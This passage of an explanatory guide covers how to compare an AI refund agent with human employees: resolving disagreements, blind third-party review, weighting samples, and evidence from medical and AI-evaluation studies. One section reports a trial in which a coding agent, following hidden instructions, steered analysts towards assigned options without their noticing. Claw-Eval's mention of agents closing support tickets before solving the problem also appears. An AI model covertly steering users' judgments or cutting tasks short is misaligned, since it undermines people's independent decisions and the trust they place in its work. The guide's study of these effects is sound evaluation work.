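Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, compared LabTurbo's new system, which tests nasal swabs for 22 respiratory infections and subtypes, with an established panel called BioFire. They tested 1,482 swabs from patients and another 240 from storage. The two systems disagreed 86 times, counting each infection separately. An independent laboratory retested the swabs with conflicting results on another company's panel, without knowing the original results. The retest matched the new system 55 times and BioFire 31 times.

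If each retest had been correct, the split of 55 to 31 would be good evidence for the new system, because its McNemar's statistic is 6.7, well above the threshold. Tai and colleagues nevertheless reclassified nothing and kept BioFire as the comparator. They point out that the retest panel has its own limitations, that the laboratory used it only on disputed swabs, and that those swabs had been stored longer by the time they were retested. A low McNemar probability makes luck an unlikely explanation for the split, but it doesn't show whether the retests were right.

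The results for rhinovirus, the usual cause of colds, show how much retesting could have changed the new system's measured accuracy. Among the patients' swabs, the new system found the virus in 172 of the 188 that BioFire had marked positive, or 91.5%. The retest found it in only 3 of the 16 that the new system had supposedly missed. It also supported the new system on 2 of the 5 swabs where only the new system had reported the virus. Revising the table to match the retests would have raised the figure to 174 of 177, or 98.3%. Some of the 13 negative retests could be correct, but others could have come from a sample that had deteriorated or held too little virus for the retest to detect. Because the new system had reported "negative" in 16 of the 21 rhinovirus disputes, a retest that tended to miss the virus would have favoured the new system.

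LabTurbo paid for the study, wrote its protocol and employed four of the authors, while the academic authors did the statistical analysis. The decision to leave the results unchanged therefore went against LabTurbo's interest.

Other studies still revise their results after investigating conflicts. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 conflicting results, could not resolve 34 of them, and reported that agreement on positive results had improved to 95.3% after the resolution testing. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* retested only the conflicting swabs for four viruses, and took as correct whatever two of the three methods reported. This procedure could not reveal a mistake shared by the new and old methods, because the two already formed a majority when they agreed. The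 study then scored both methods against a standard that each had helped to set.

### Reviewing disagreements in one direction

A company may be tempted to review only the disagreements that worry it most. The refund shop might check only the tickets on which the agent would have paid more than the employee did, since overpayment costs it money. There are 55 such tickets among the 120, and on the other 65 the agent would have paid less. Suppose the 120 verdicts divide as follows:

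| | Agent paid more | Agent paid less | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the agent was right** | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| **Only the employee was right** | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| **Neither was right** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Both were acceptable** | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| **Total** | 55 | 65 | 120 |

If the shop reviews only the 55 tickets in the first column, the employees appear ahead by 6 tickets, or 0.6 points. If it reviews only the other 65, the agent appears ahead by 24 tickets, or 2.4 points. Reviewing every disagreement at least shows which party is more accurate, but reviewing only those in one direction may not.

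The same effect occurred in the respiratory study. In 35 of the conflicts over patients' swabs, only BioFire had reported an infection, and the retest matched the new system in 26 (74%). In the other 33, only the new system had reported an infection, and the retest matched it in 16 (48%). A laboratory that retested only the first group would have formed a much better impression of the new system than one that retested only the second.

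Review can become one-sided unintentionally. Customers rarely complain about refunds that are too large, so a shop that reviews only complaints mostly sees refunds that were too small. The same problem arises in legal document review if only one side's appeals reach the adjudicator.

### Two designs with control samples

Two 2026 studies sent both disagreements and agreements to human reviewers. They compared automated judges with each other, so their findings are little evidence about agents and employees, but their designs would work equally well for refunds.

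*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 300 tasks, many of them office work such as handling emails and calendars. It also compares how well two systems spot the agents' mistakes. One was a single LLM judge that had the agent's conversation, its tool calls and the grading code. The other was a hybrid system that combined fixed rules, server logs and an LLM judge. The single LLM judge missed 12 safety violations that the hybrid system had flagged, such as closing a support ticket before solving the problem, and 15 cases in which an agent had failed to recover from a technical error.

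Two human reviewers examined all 27 cases along with 100 controls. Both graders had flagged a problem in 50 of the controls, and neither had in the other 50. The reviewers saw all the evidence but did not know what either grader had decided or which cases were controls. They agreed with the hybrid system on all 12 safety cases and on 13 of the 15 recovery cases. They also agreed with the graders on 94% of the controls that both had flagged and 96% of those that neither had.

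This is strong evidence that the hybrid system's extra flags were mostly justified. It is weaker evidence about overall accuracy, because all 27 disagreements were cases that the hybrid system had flagged and the LLM judge had passed. The reviewers also found a problem in 2 of the 50 control cases, which both graders had passed, for a confirmation rate of 96%. If the same share of 2,000 passed cases had problems, about 80 problems would go undetected, roughly three times the number of cases in dispute. Ye and colleagues make no such projection. They describe the controls as a matched set for calibrating the review, and a projection would require a random sample of agreements.

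Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used a more complete design. They compared JEV, a cheap model that returns a verdict and a probability but no explanation, with OpenAI's GPT-6 on test questions that already had answer labels. From a set of 990 items, they selected 183 for human review:

| Judges' answers compared with the existing label | Items | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one judge matched it | 108 | All |
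| Neither judge matched it | 55 | All |
| Both judges matched it | 827 | 20 |

Every item had only two possible answers, so the two judges had agreed on the 55 items where neither matched the label. An ordinary control sample would have picked up only a few of these. Li and colleagues used the labels to find them, so they could review the agreements most likely to be shared mistakes. In one of the three tests, which asked whether answers were supported by evidence, the reviewers sided with the judges against the label on 24 of 26 such items. A refund shop could similarly review every agreed ticket that a supervisor later reversed.

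Li and colleagues estimated the gap as in the refund example, scoring each item +1 if the reviewers favoured JEV, −1 if they favoured GPT-6 and 0 otherwise. On 350 difficult questions, the reviewers favoured GPT-6 in 57 disagreements, JEV in 1 and neither in 11. This puts JEV 16 points behind, (1 − 57)/350, and leaves little doubt about the result. On the 240 evidence questions, the split was 8 to 2, a gap of 2.5 points. Li and colleagues' confidence interval for this gap excludes zero, but McNemar's statistic is only 3.6, and ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time.

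They also describe their corrected accuracy figures as a check on the original results rather than new measurements, because they corrected labels only on the items they reviewed. The 20 controls are too few to support firm conclusions about the 827 items where both judges matched the label. The reviewers found none of the 20 labels clearly wrong, but that would happen about 12% of the time even if a tenth of such labels were wrong. The reviewers were members of the research team, and an author who had seen the overall results settled 39 of the items.

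### When there are too many disagreements

A department may have more disagreements than it can review. Suppose it runs the agent on 10,000 tickets, finds 1,200 disagreements and has time to review 300. The simplest approach is to choose 300 at random, so each represents four. But a random sample would probably include only about 15 of the 60 disagreements that involve more than $500, and those may be the ones the department cares about most.

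It can instead review all 60 and choose 240 of the other 1,140 at random, so that each of the 240 represents 4.75 tickets. Suppose the verdicts are:

| | Disagreements | Reviewed | Only agent right | Only employee right | Agent's weighted lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Over $500** | 60 | 60 | 20 | 34 | −14 |
| **$500 or less** | 1,140 | 240 | 110 | 70 | +190 |
| **Total** | 1,200 | 300 | 130 | 104 | +176 |

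The agent leads by 176 tickets in 10,000, or about 1.8 percentage points. Without weights, its lead of 26 tickets in the 300 reviewed would wrongly suggest a lead of 104 tickets overall, or 1.0 point. The breakdown also shows that the agent is behind on expensive tickets, which matters if the department can restrict it to small refunds. The cost of each error still needs a separate calculation.

Rare types of case need similar treatment. If customs disputes make up 1% of the disagreements, a random sample of 300 will contain about three. The respiratory study had this problem with uncommon infections. Of the 22 infections and subtypes on the panel, 10 had fewer than 20 positive swabs among the 1,482 patients, and 3 had none. Tai and colleagues therefore added stored swabs chosen for their earlier results, and made samples of four infections in the laboratory. They reported these results separately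 because the extra samples did not represent ordinary patients. A department could pull old customs disputes from its archive to see how the agent handles them, but it should leave them out of the overall accuracy figure.

Another option is to concentrate on cases where the agent was unsure, if it reports a confidence level. JEV's confidence was a fairly good guide across 4,850 test questions. JEV matched the existing labels on only 55% of the questions where its confidence was below 0.6, and on 98% of the 2,332 where it was fully confident. Reviewing the low-confidence questions would therefore find many mistakes per hour of work.

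A department that skipped the confident cases would find the disagreements, but it would also miss most of the shared mistakes that JEV made with full confidence. JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of those 2,332 items. JEV got about 50 of them (2%) wrong, and GPT-6 got almost all of the same ones wrong, at least according to labels that were themselves sometimes wrong.

Confidence is also much more informative for some models and tasks than for others. On two of the tests, JEV made 21% and 12% of its mistakes at a confidence of 0.9 or higher. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made 53% and 68% of its mistakes at that level, so reviewing only its answers below 0.9 would have missed more than half of them. When JEV had to detect false statements in long answers without reference material, its confidence averaged 0.91 but distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones no better than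 chance.

A department can use the agent's confidence to decide how heavily to sample each group, provided it reviews some cases from every group, including cases where the agent was certain and the human worker agreed. It should set the sampling rates before anyone sees the verdicts and record the rate with each case. Otherwise it cannot reliably calculate the weights afterwards.

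## How is a blind third-party review run, and when does the blinding fail?

In a blind review, an adjudicator rules on the tickets the refund shop has picked. The adjudicator sees each ticket and both decisions without knowing which one the agent made. Removing the names is rarely enough to hide this, because agents and employees tend to write differently and a ticket's later history usually shows what the employee did.

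### Preparing the tickets

The shop first needs adjudicators with no stake in the result. The employees' supervisor may have taught them the habits in question, the team that built the agent wants to launch it, and the employees' colleagues may worry about their jobs. But an adjudicator must also know the refund policy well, which rules out most outsiders. Staff from another branch or a retired supervisor may be the best compromise.

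*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models' work with professionals' work on tasks from 44 occupations, such as accounting and nursing. Experts in the same occupation ranked the work without labels showing who or what had produced it. The graders knew the work, but they had a possible stake in the outcome because they made their living from it. OpenAI, which ran the study, also had a possible stake because it makes some of the models.

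The shop then rebuilds each ticket as it stood when the decision was due, leaving out every later message, payment and complaint. An adjudicator who knows that the customer later sent proof of damage may mark a refusal as wrong even though it was reasonable at the time. Later events also break the blinding, because the shop carried out only the employee's decision. A payment record or an angry reply to a refusal therefore shows which decision was the employee's.

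Sometimes only later evidence can settle the facts, such as when a courier confirms that a parcel never arrived. Adjudicators can then rule twice, first on the frozen ticket and then with the courier's record added but the payment history still hidden. The first verdict shows whether a decision was sound given the information available, and the second shows whether it was correct.

Next, someone who won't be adjudicating rewrites both decisions in one format. Suppose a £40 parcel arrived late, and the policy promises a full refund on one page and caps it at half the price on another:

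| | As recorded | As the adjudicator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee** | "ok to refund 40, came late" | Full refund, £40. Ground: late delivery. |
| **Agent** | "The parcel arrived four days after the guaranteed date. Under section 4.2 of the Delivery Policy, the customer is eligible for a refund of 50% of the purchase price." | Partial refund, £20. Ground: late delivery. |

A language model can do the rewriting, but a person should check a sample, because the model might make a muddled decision seem clearer than it was or add a reason that the employee never gave.

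Finally, the shop randomises which decision comes first, with the agent first on half of the tickets. In the invented results for the 120 disagreements, both decisions were acceptable on 24, and the agent was ahead by 18 tickets overall. Suppose an adjudicator can't choose between the two decisions on those 24 and picks the first one each time. If the agent always came first, it would gain 24 undeserved wins, which is more than its lead. With a random order, the agent and the human workers would each win about half of the 24.

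*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, took both of these precautions. It used a language model to judge AI systems' work against experts' work on GDPval tasks. A single pipeline extracted the content of both pieces of work and removed identifying details, and the researchers balanced which piece came first.

### Collecting the verdicts

Two adjudicators rule on each ticket separately, and a third rules when they differ. Experts who graded the same work for GDPval agreed 71% of the time, if a tie against a win counts as half an agreement. At that rate, the shop would need a third adjudicator on at least 35 of its 120 tickets, though refund decisions are probably easier to agree on than an accountant's report.

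The third adjudicator shouldn't see the first two verdicts or know the running score. It also helps to mix in some tickets the first two agreed on, so that the third doesn't assume every ticket is disputed.

Adjudicators need three options besides "A" and "B", the labels that hide which answer is the agent's and which is the employee's. "Both acceptable" covers arguable cases. "Neither" covers tickets that both parties got wrong, which a forced choice would count as a win for one of them. "Cannot tell" covers tickets with missing evidence, such as a phone call that nobody wrote down. Tired adjudicators may overuse it to avoid difficult tickets, so the shop should ask them to name the missing evidence. If all three adjudicators give different verdicts, the ticket can stay unresolved, and the shop can calculate the agent's lead twice, first counting all such tickets for the agent and then counting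 them all for the employee.

Before learning what anyone else thought, each adjudicator also records the policy clause and the fact that decided the case. A colleague can check a reason like "Clause 4.2, delivered four days late", but not one like "B seems fairer".

The shop waits until all the verdicts are in before asking the adjudicators to guess which decision in each pair was the agent's, because asking earlier might prompt them to look for clues. An adjudicator guessing at random would get about 60 of 120 pairs right, and would score between 50 and 70 about 95% of the time. A score of 90 would show that the adjudicator could usually tell which decision was the agent's.

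A moderately high score is harder to interpret. On 90 of the tickets, only one party was right, and on 54 of those it was the agent. An adjudicator who assumes that the better decision is always the agent's would correctly identify the agent's decision on 54 of the 90 (60%) without noticing anything about its style. An adjudicator who assumes the opposite would be right on only 36 (40%). The shop should therefore also ask adjudicators what they based their guesses on.

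### Three forms of review

The adjudicator can decide the case afresh, choose between two hidden answers, or check one answer whose author is known.

| What the adjudicator does | What can distort the verdict |
|---|---|
| Decides the case before seeing either answer | The adjudicator's own mistakes and habits; treating an acceptable alternative as an error |
| Chooses between two answers without names | Order, length and polish; comparing the answers with each other and not with the rule |
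| Checks one answer, knowing who gave it | Opinions about AI or about the employee; reluctance to overturn an existing answer |

Deciding the case afresh keeps either answer from influencing the adjudicator, but it makes the adjudicator in effect another employee. If the adjudicator, like the shop's staff, learned to refuse damage claims without a photograph, an agent that correctly grants such a claim will look wrong. The method also needs a second step for arguable cases. If an insurer's rule allows either repair or a cash payment, an adjudicator who would have chosen repair shouldn't automatically mark a cash payment as an error.

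This form of review has the advantage of hiding the control sample. The adjudicator sees only the ticket, so they can't tell whether the agent and the employee agreed on it. Showing the two answers side by side would reveal the control tickets, because their answers match.

The drawback of making a fresh decision is the time it takes. On the GDPval tasks that experts graded, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's version, so redoing every task would have taken almost four times as long as grading it. For a refund ticket, the difference may be only a minute or two, which makes a fresh decision much more practical.

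Choosing between two answers is quicker and makes small differences easier to notice. But adjudicators may ask which answer is better without asking whether either is right. If the agent offers a £20 refund and the employee offers £40 on an item that the policy excludes from refunds, the comparison draws attention to the amount and away from the exclusion.

Many companies already do quality control by checking a single answer whose author is named. A supervisor reads the agent's decisions and marks the mistakes. This is the weakest of the three methods for settling disagreements, because the adjudicator knows whose work is under suspicion.

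GDPval included a review of roughly this kind. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts how bad OpenAI's GPT-5 deliverables were when they had lost to the professional's version. The rating options referred openly to the model's work and the human's. The experts judged the model's work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the ratings, but in 23% they reversed the original verdict and judged it better than the professional's.

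It is unclear whether knowing the author and the earlier result raised or lowered that 23%, since nobody rated the same work blind. The 23% also can't simply be added to GPT-5's score, because the second round covered only its losses, and new graders would presumably have overturned some of its wins too.

For most office decisions, combining the first two forms is probably best. The adjudicator decides the case and records the decision so that it can't be changed, then sees the two hidden answers and gives a verdict on them. If the verdict differs from the initial decision, the shop can see that the answers changed the adjudicator's mind and ask why.

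### What an "AI" label does to a verdict

Experiments have found that people judge identical material differently depending on who they think produced it, but which source they favour varies. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had people estimate a stranger's weight from a photograph and then gave them all the same advice. On average, people moved about 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and about 30% if they thought it came from other people. Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

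In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found the opposite bias. They showed 2,280 people medical advice that was identical except for its supposed source. When people believed an AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor, they rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it.

In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (2023), Zhang and Gosline studied advertising and campaign texts. People rated a text more highly when they knew a human expert had written it, but knowing that AI had been involved did not change their ratings. Just telling adjudicators which answer is the employee's could therefore bias them.

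None of the participants were applying a written refund policy, and opinions of AI may have changed since. The experiments can't show which way a particular shop's adjudicators would lean, but even a small lean could matter. If seeing a label led adjudicators to give the employees nine of the agent's wins, the agent's 54–36 lead in the refund example would become a 45–45 tie.

A company can measure how much labels sway its own adjudicators by adding some extra pairs of answers that don't count towards the result. It labels the two answers correctly for half of the adjudicators and swaps the labels for the other half. If the same answer does better when it carries the employee's label, the adjudicators favour employees. The adjudicators should agree beforehand to a test that may include false labels. A small test will detect only a large effect. With 60 verdicts under each labelling, the difference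 would have to be about 18 percentage points to stand out from chance.

### How style gives the agent away

GDPval's researchers removed model names from the filenames, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may still have recognised the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The researchers left the style and content unchanged because they wanted to judge the work as the models had produced it. Blinding also failed in comparisons of medical agents with doctors at Doctronic and Cedars-Sinai.

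A refund agent leaves similar traces. It may write in complete sentences, quote clause numbers and answer within seconds at three in the morning. Using a template and removing timestamps hides these traces, but not a habit of offering £17.43 where an employee would round up to £20, because the amount is part of the decision under review. An adjudicator who has seen a few dozen pairs may learn to spot such patterns. Giving each adjudicator fewer tickets makes this less likely.

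Templates can also reveal who made a decision. If the agent gives a reason for every decision and the employees give one for a third of theirs, a blank reason field almost always means an employee made the decision. The shop can hide that field for both or, better, require employees to fill it in from the start of the shadow comparison.

Rewriting can also remove information that the adjudicator needs. For example, "Partial refund, but I can't tell from the photo whether the jacket has been worn" becomes "Partial refund. Ground: used item", which omits the employee's justified doubt. A confidence field with the same few options for both parties would preserve some of that doubt. Rewriting doesn't work for replies to customers, because their wording is part of what the adjudicator has to judge.

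GDPval's results by file type show why it is hard to decide how much to remove. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text, but 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. GPT-5 won 22% on plain text and 36% on spreadsheets. Attractive formatting may have impressed the graders, who favoured Claude particularly for its layout and GPT-5 for its accuracy. But the plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work, so the comparison isn't a clean test of formatting.

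Formatting had some effect. When Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to check its files thoroughly, including how they looked on the page, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Whether to count that as bias depends on the task. A client pays for a presentation that looks good, so stripping out the layout would remove part of the work. But formatting has no bearing on how much a customer should be refunded, so favoring a refund decision for its formatting would be bias.

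### GDPval's results

Professionals drew the 220 tasks in the graded part of GDPval from their own work and supplied the human deliverables. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded every attempt. In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as or better than the professional's.

The scores have risen a great deal since. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, gives these rates of wins or ties:

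| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

The professional's version therefore beat GPT-5.5's outright in only about 15% of comparisons. Newer models would probably do better still, but OpenAI's later announcements don't give a comparable figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) uses a variant called GDPval-AA v2, which reports Elo ratings based on competitors' results against one another. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means GPT-5.6 Sol would win about four out of five direct comparisons with GPT-5.5, but it doesn't show how often either would beat a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* doesn't list a GDPval result.

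These figures are good evidence that experts now usually like the models' work at least as much as a professional's, but weaker evidence of who is right when an agent and an employee disagree. Graders ranked whole deliverables partly on structure and style, so a model could win with a clearer report that contained a wrong number. Counting ties as successes also favours the model. In the refund example, the agent's 54 wins out of 120 would become 78 "wins or ties".

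The tasks were also unusually well suited to the models. Each came with full instructions and the necessary files, and Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that depended on unwritten knowledge or on talking to other people. When they gave GPT-5 shorter instructions and left it to work out the context, it did worse. An employee's advantage on a difficult refund ticket may be knowing this kind of context.

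### Should adjudicators see the agent's reasons?

There are good arguments for showing the adjudicator the agent's reasons. The agent may have found an exception on page 30 of the policy that the adjudicator would otherwise miss. Its reasons can also show that it reached the right decision by luck, for example by misreading two dates in ways that cancelled out. An agent that does this will probably get similar tickets wrong later.

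There are two arguments against showing the adjudicator each side's reasons. Detailed reasons make the agent easy to recognise, and they may persuade the adjudicator even when the case could go either way. An agent can produce a fluent justification for every ticket, while a busy employee may write three words.

A trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 shows how strong this kind of persuasion can be. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour. The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

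The analysts faced four decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026) lists them in *AI advice and expert judgment*; one was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour in each decision. The agent made the best honest case for that option, but its hidden instructions were to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other.

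The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The agent's assigned view on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). But the four earlier coin tosses alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

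In 77% of the decisions studied in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. When the analyst had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. Recording an adjudicator's first decision is therefore useful mainly because the shop can compare it with the final one, and less because it will keep the adjudicator from switching.

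When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The trial studied people doing a job with an agent, so applying its results to adjudicators is an inference. An adjudicator reads two finished decisions, knows that they conflict, and doesn't converse with the agent. Those differences should make adjudicators harder to sway, so the 86% figure shouldn't be applied to them. The analysts were also new to the subject of farming, worked on a single task with artificial data, and used an agent told to take sides. Ordinary agents have preferences too, though. Cornelißen reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no assigned side.

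The trial is most relevant to arguable cases, because its analysts were also choosing between two defensible options. If adjudicators see a well-written argument for only one side of such a case, they may record a win for that side when the accurate verdict is "both acceptable". This could affect up to 24 tickets in the refund example. Asking the adjudicators whether the agent's reasons influenced them probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because few of the trial's analysts mentioned the agent.

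The shop can hold back the agent's reasons until the adjudicator has given a verdict and still get most of their benefit. It then shows the reasons for both decisions in the same format and at similar length. If the employee left none, someone who isn't adjudicating can write the best case for the employee's decision from the ticket. To change the verdict, the adjudicator has to point to a fact or clause that the first reading missed. If one side just sounds more convincing than before, the first verdict stands, and a second adjudicator can consider whether the case was arguable all along.

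## When outside reviewers decided, who turned out to be right?

Outside reviewers have favored the AI in some studies and the human in others. In one, a panel preferred the AI's answer in 102 of 110 disagreements. In another, the adjudicator sided with the human in 544 of 546. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where the AI is often a program that recommends a prescription or marks up a scan, not an agent that acts alone.

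### Urgent care at Cedars-Sinai

Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles medical centre, runs an online urgent-care clinic with K Health, a technology company. Patients answer about 25 questions in a structured chat. K Health's AI, which combines machine-learning models with rules based on medical guidelines, then suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician sees the patient by video and makes the decisions. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI's suggestions with the physicians' decisions in 461 visits.

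The researchers counted a visit as an agreement only if the type of diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals all matched, which happened in 262 visits (57%). Physician adjudicators then reviewed all 199 disagreements and a random sample of 85 agreements, and the researchers weighted the results to represent all 461 visits. Two adjudicators rated each side's decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. A third joined them if their ratings differed by more than one grade.

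The adjudicators rated the AI higher in 20.8% of visits, the physician higher in 11.3%, and the two equal in 67.9%. They rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' in 67.1%. They considered 2.8% of the AI's recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

A lower rating doesn't always mean a wrong decision. If "optimal" and "reasonable" both count as right, the AI was right in 86% of visits and the physicians in 79%. Both sides' decisions were rated inadequate or worse in about 5% of visits. Even if the two sides' ratings tied in every visit where they agreed, they also tied in about a quarter of the visits where they disagreed.

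The adjudicators gave reasons for the 111 disagreements in which the ratings differed and at least one side was rated inadequate or worse. The AI did better in 71 of these and the physician in 40.

| Better rating | Main reasons | Share of the 111 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | Physician skipped useful tests or treated without them | 22.8% |
| | Physician departed from guidelines, for example by prescribing antibiotics for a virus | 16.3% |
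| | Physician didn't refer the patient for in-person care | 15.2% |
| | Physician overlooked a warning sign | 4.4% |
| **Physician** | AI sent the patient to an emergency department unnecessarily | 8.0% |
| | Patient's account changed between the chat and the video visit | 6.2% |
| | AI didn't refer the patient for in-person care | 5.9% |
| | AI's diagnosis didn't fit what the physician saw on video | 4.4% |

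Most of the physicians' losses came from leaving out a step that a guideline recommends. In about 12 of the physicians' 40 wins, the physician had heard or seen something during the visit that the AI didn't know. A photograph or a follow-up question might have helped the AI in those visits, but better reasoning would not have.

The AI's advantage also depended heavily on the patient's symptoms. It did better in 41% of visits for urinary symptoms and worse in 9%. For respiratory symptoms the figures were 16% and 12%, and for vaginal symptoms they were 14% each. Urinary visits made up about a fifth of all visits but well over a third of those where the AI did better.

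The 7-point lead warrants caution for several reasons. The adjudicators could tell which recommendations came from the AI because its output had a different format. K Health sponsored the study and its employees took part in the adjudication, although academic and hospital researchers designed the study and led the interpretation. The adjudicators read transcripts and didn't watch the videos, so they could easily have missed something the physician saw but didn't mention. Their definition of "optimal" included following guidelines, which probably helped an AI with guidelines built in.

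The choice of visits favoured the AI too. Zeltzer and colleagues included only symptoms on which it had already proved accurate. They also left out 133 visits, about a fifth of the otherwise eligible visits with complete records, in which the AI had withheld its recommendations because it was unsure whether the patient needed emergency care. Similarly, if a refund agent passed a fifth of its tickets to an employee, comparing its decisions with employees' on the rest would test it only on the tickets that were easier for it.

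It is harder to say whether the physicians' access to the AI's advice favored them or the AI. They had to scroll down to see the advice, and nobody recorded how often they did. If a physician adopted a good suggestion, the AI lost a likely win because the two then agreed. Adopting a bad suggestion made both wrong in a case the physician would probably have won. The study therefore compares the AI with physicians who may have used it, rather than with physicians working alone.

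Many of the disagreements were also close calls. The adjudicators needed a third colleague in 114 of the 199 disagreements, but in only 2 of the 85 agreements.

### The Doctronic disagreements

In Hayat and colleagues' study of Doctronic's medical agent, a physician reviewed 97 apparent mismatches between the agent's and the clinician's diagnoses. The physician favoured the agent in 35 cases and the clinician in 9, and couldn't decide 17. The other 36 were false mismatches.

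The study's abstract describes the diagnoses in all 53 remaining cases as "equivalent". That is fair for the 36 false mismatches, but in the other 17 the reviewers could not tell which diagnosis was better, which is different from finding them equally good.

Those 17 cases could change the result. If we treat them as ties, the agent leads by 26 of the 500 visits, or 5.2 percentage points, and McNemar's statistic is 15.4, far above the 3.84 threshold for significance. If the clinician was right in all 17, the agent's lead falls to 1.8 points and the statistic to 1.3, so the lead could easily be due to chance. If the agent was right in all 17, it leads by 8.6 points.

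Two visits in the study's appendix illustrate these verdicts. In the first, a woman had pain in her side a week after finishing antibiotics for a urinary infection. The agent ranked kidney stones as the first possibility and a kidney infection as the second, and proposed urine tests and a scan. The clinician wrote "flank pain" as the diagnosis, recommended ibuprofen and told her which symptoms to watch for. The reviewer preferred the agent's note.

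In the second, a woman had a sore throat and an upset stomach. The agent's leading diagnosis was a viral infection. The clinician diagnosed strep throat after learning that the patient's daughter had been diagnosed with it a few days earlier. The agent's note doesn't mention the daughter. The reviewer considered neither note better, but the clinician had a good reason to diagnose strep, which the agent apparently lacked.

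The agent's wins may also have made little difference to treatment. An LLM judge found the two treatment plans compatible in 496 of the 500 visits. If the judge was right, at most 4 of the 35 wins involved incompatible plans, and most of the wins concerned the diagnosis or the reasoning in the notes.

This evidence is weaker than the Cedars-Sinai study's. A single physician gave all the verdicts and could recognise the agent's notes after a few pairs. The clinicians had received the agent's note before each visit. All the study's authors own equity in Doctronic. The visits took place in March 2025, though, and language models have improved a great deal since.

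### A blinded panel in Lima

The most one-sided result in favour of an AI comes from the study with the best blinding. OneChoice, made by Arkstone Medical Solutions, combines machine learning with human input to recommend antibiotics. *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists* (Gómez de la Torre, Frenkel and colleagues, 2026) tested it against 194 physicians in Lima, Peru.

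The physicians and OneChoice received the same information about real urinary infections, including which bacterium the laboratory had found and which antibiotics worked against it. The physicians gave 224 answers on 42 cases, and their first choice matched OneChoice's in 114 of those answers. An outside panel of experts, who didn't know the source of either recommendation, favoured OneChoice in 102 of the 110 disagreements and the physician in 8.

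Gómez de la Torre and colleagues warn against concluding that OneChoice is better overall, because the panel did not review the answers that matched. But checking those answers would not change the difference in accuracy. If exactly one recommendation was right in each disagreement, OneChoice's accuracy would be 42 percentage points higher, or (102 − 8)/224.

The warning is still justified because that assumption is doubtful. A match required the same drug, dose, interval and duration, so a physician who chose the same drug for a different number of days counted as disagreeing. The panel's verdicts show which recommendation it preferred, but the results have no category for cases where both were acceptable. In some of the 102 wins, the losing prescription may also have been reasonable.

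The disagreements were also not independent, because OneChoice gave one first choice per case and a single good recommendation could beat several physicians. The study's confidence interval of 86% to 96% for OneChoice's share of wins doesn't account for this. The physicians were also answering a survey rather than treating patients, and several of the study's authors work for Arkstone.

The results for specialists show why the share of wins alone can be misleading. The panel favoured OneChoice in 22 of its 24 disagreements with infectious-disease specialists (92%) and in 80 of its 86 disagreements with other physicians (93%). But the specialists disagreed with it much less often, so OneChoice led them by 29 points, compared with 48 for the other physicians.

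### Two studies that favoured radiologists

In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026), Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy compared an FDA-cleared AI tool with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans. The tool finds and measures lung nodules, small growths that are occasionally cancerous. Its output differed from the report on 546 scans (84%). A specialist radiologist reviewed the differences and agreed with the original report on all but two.

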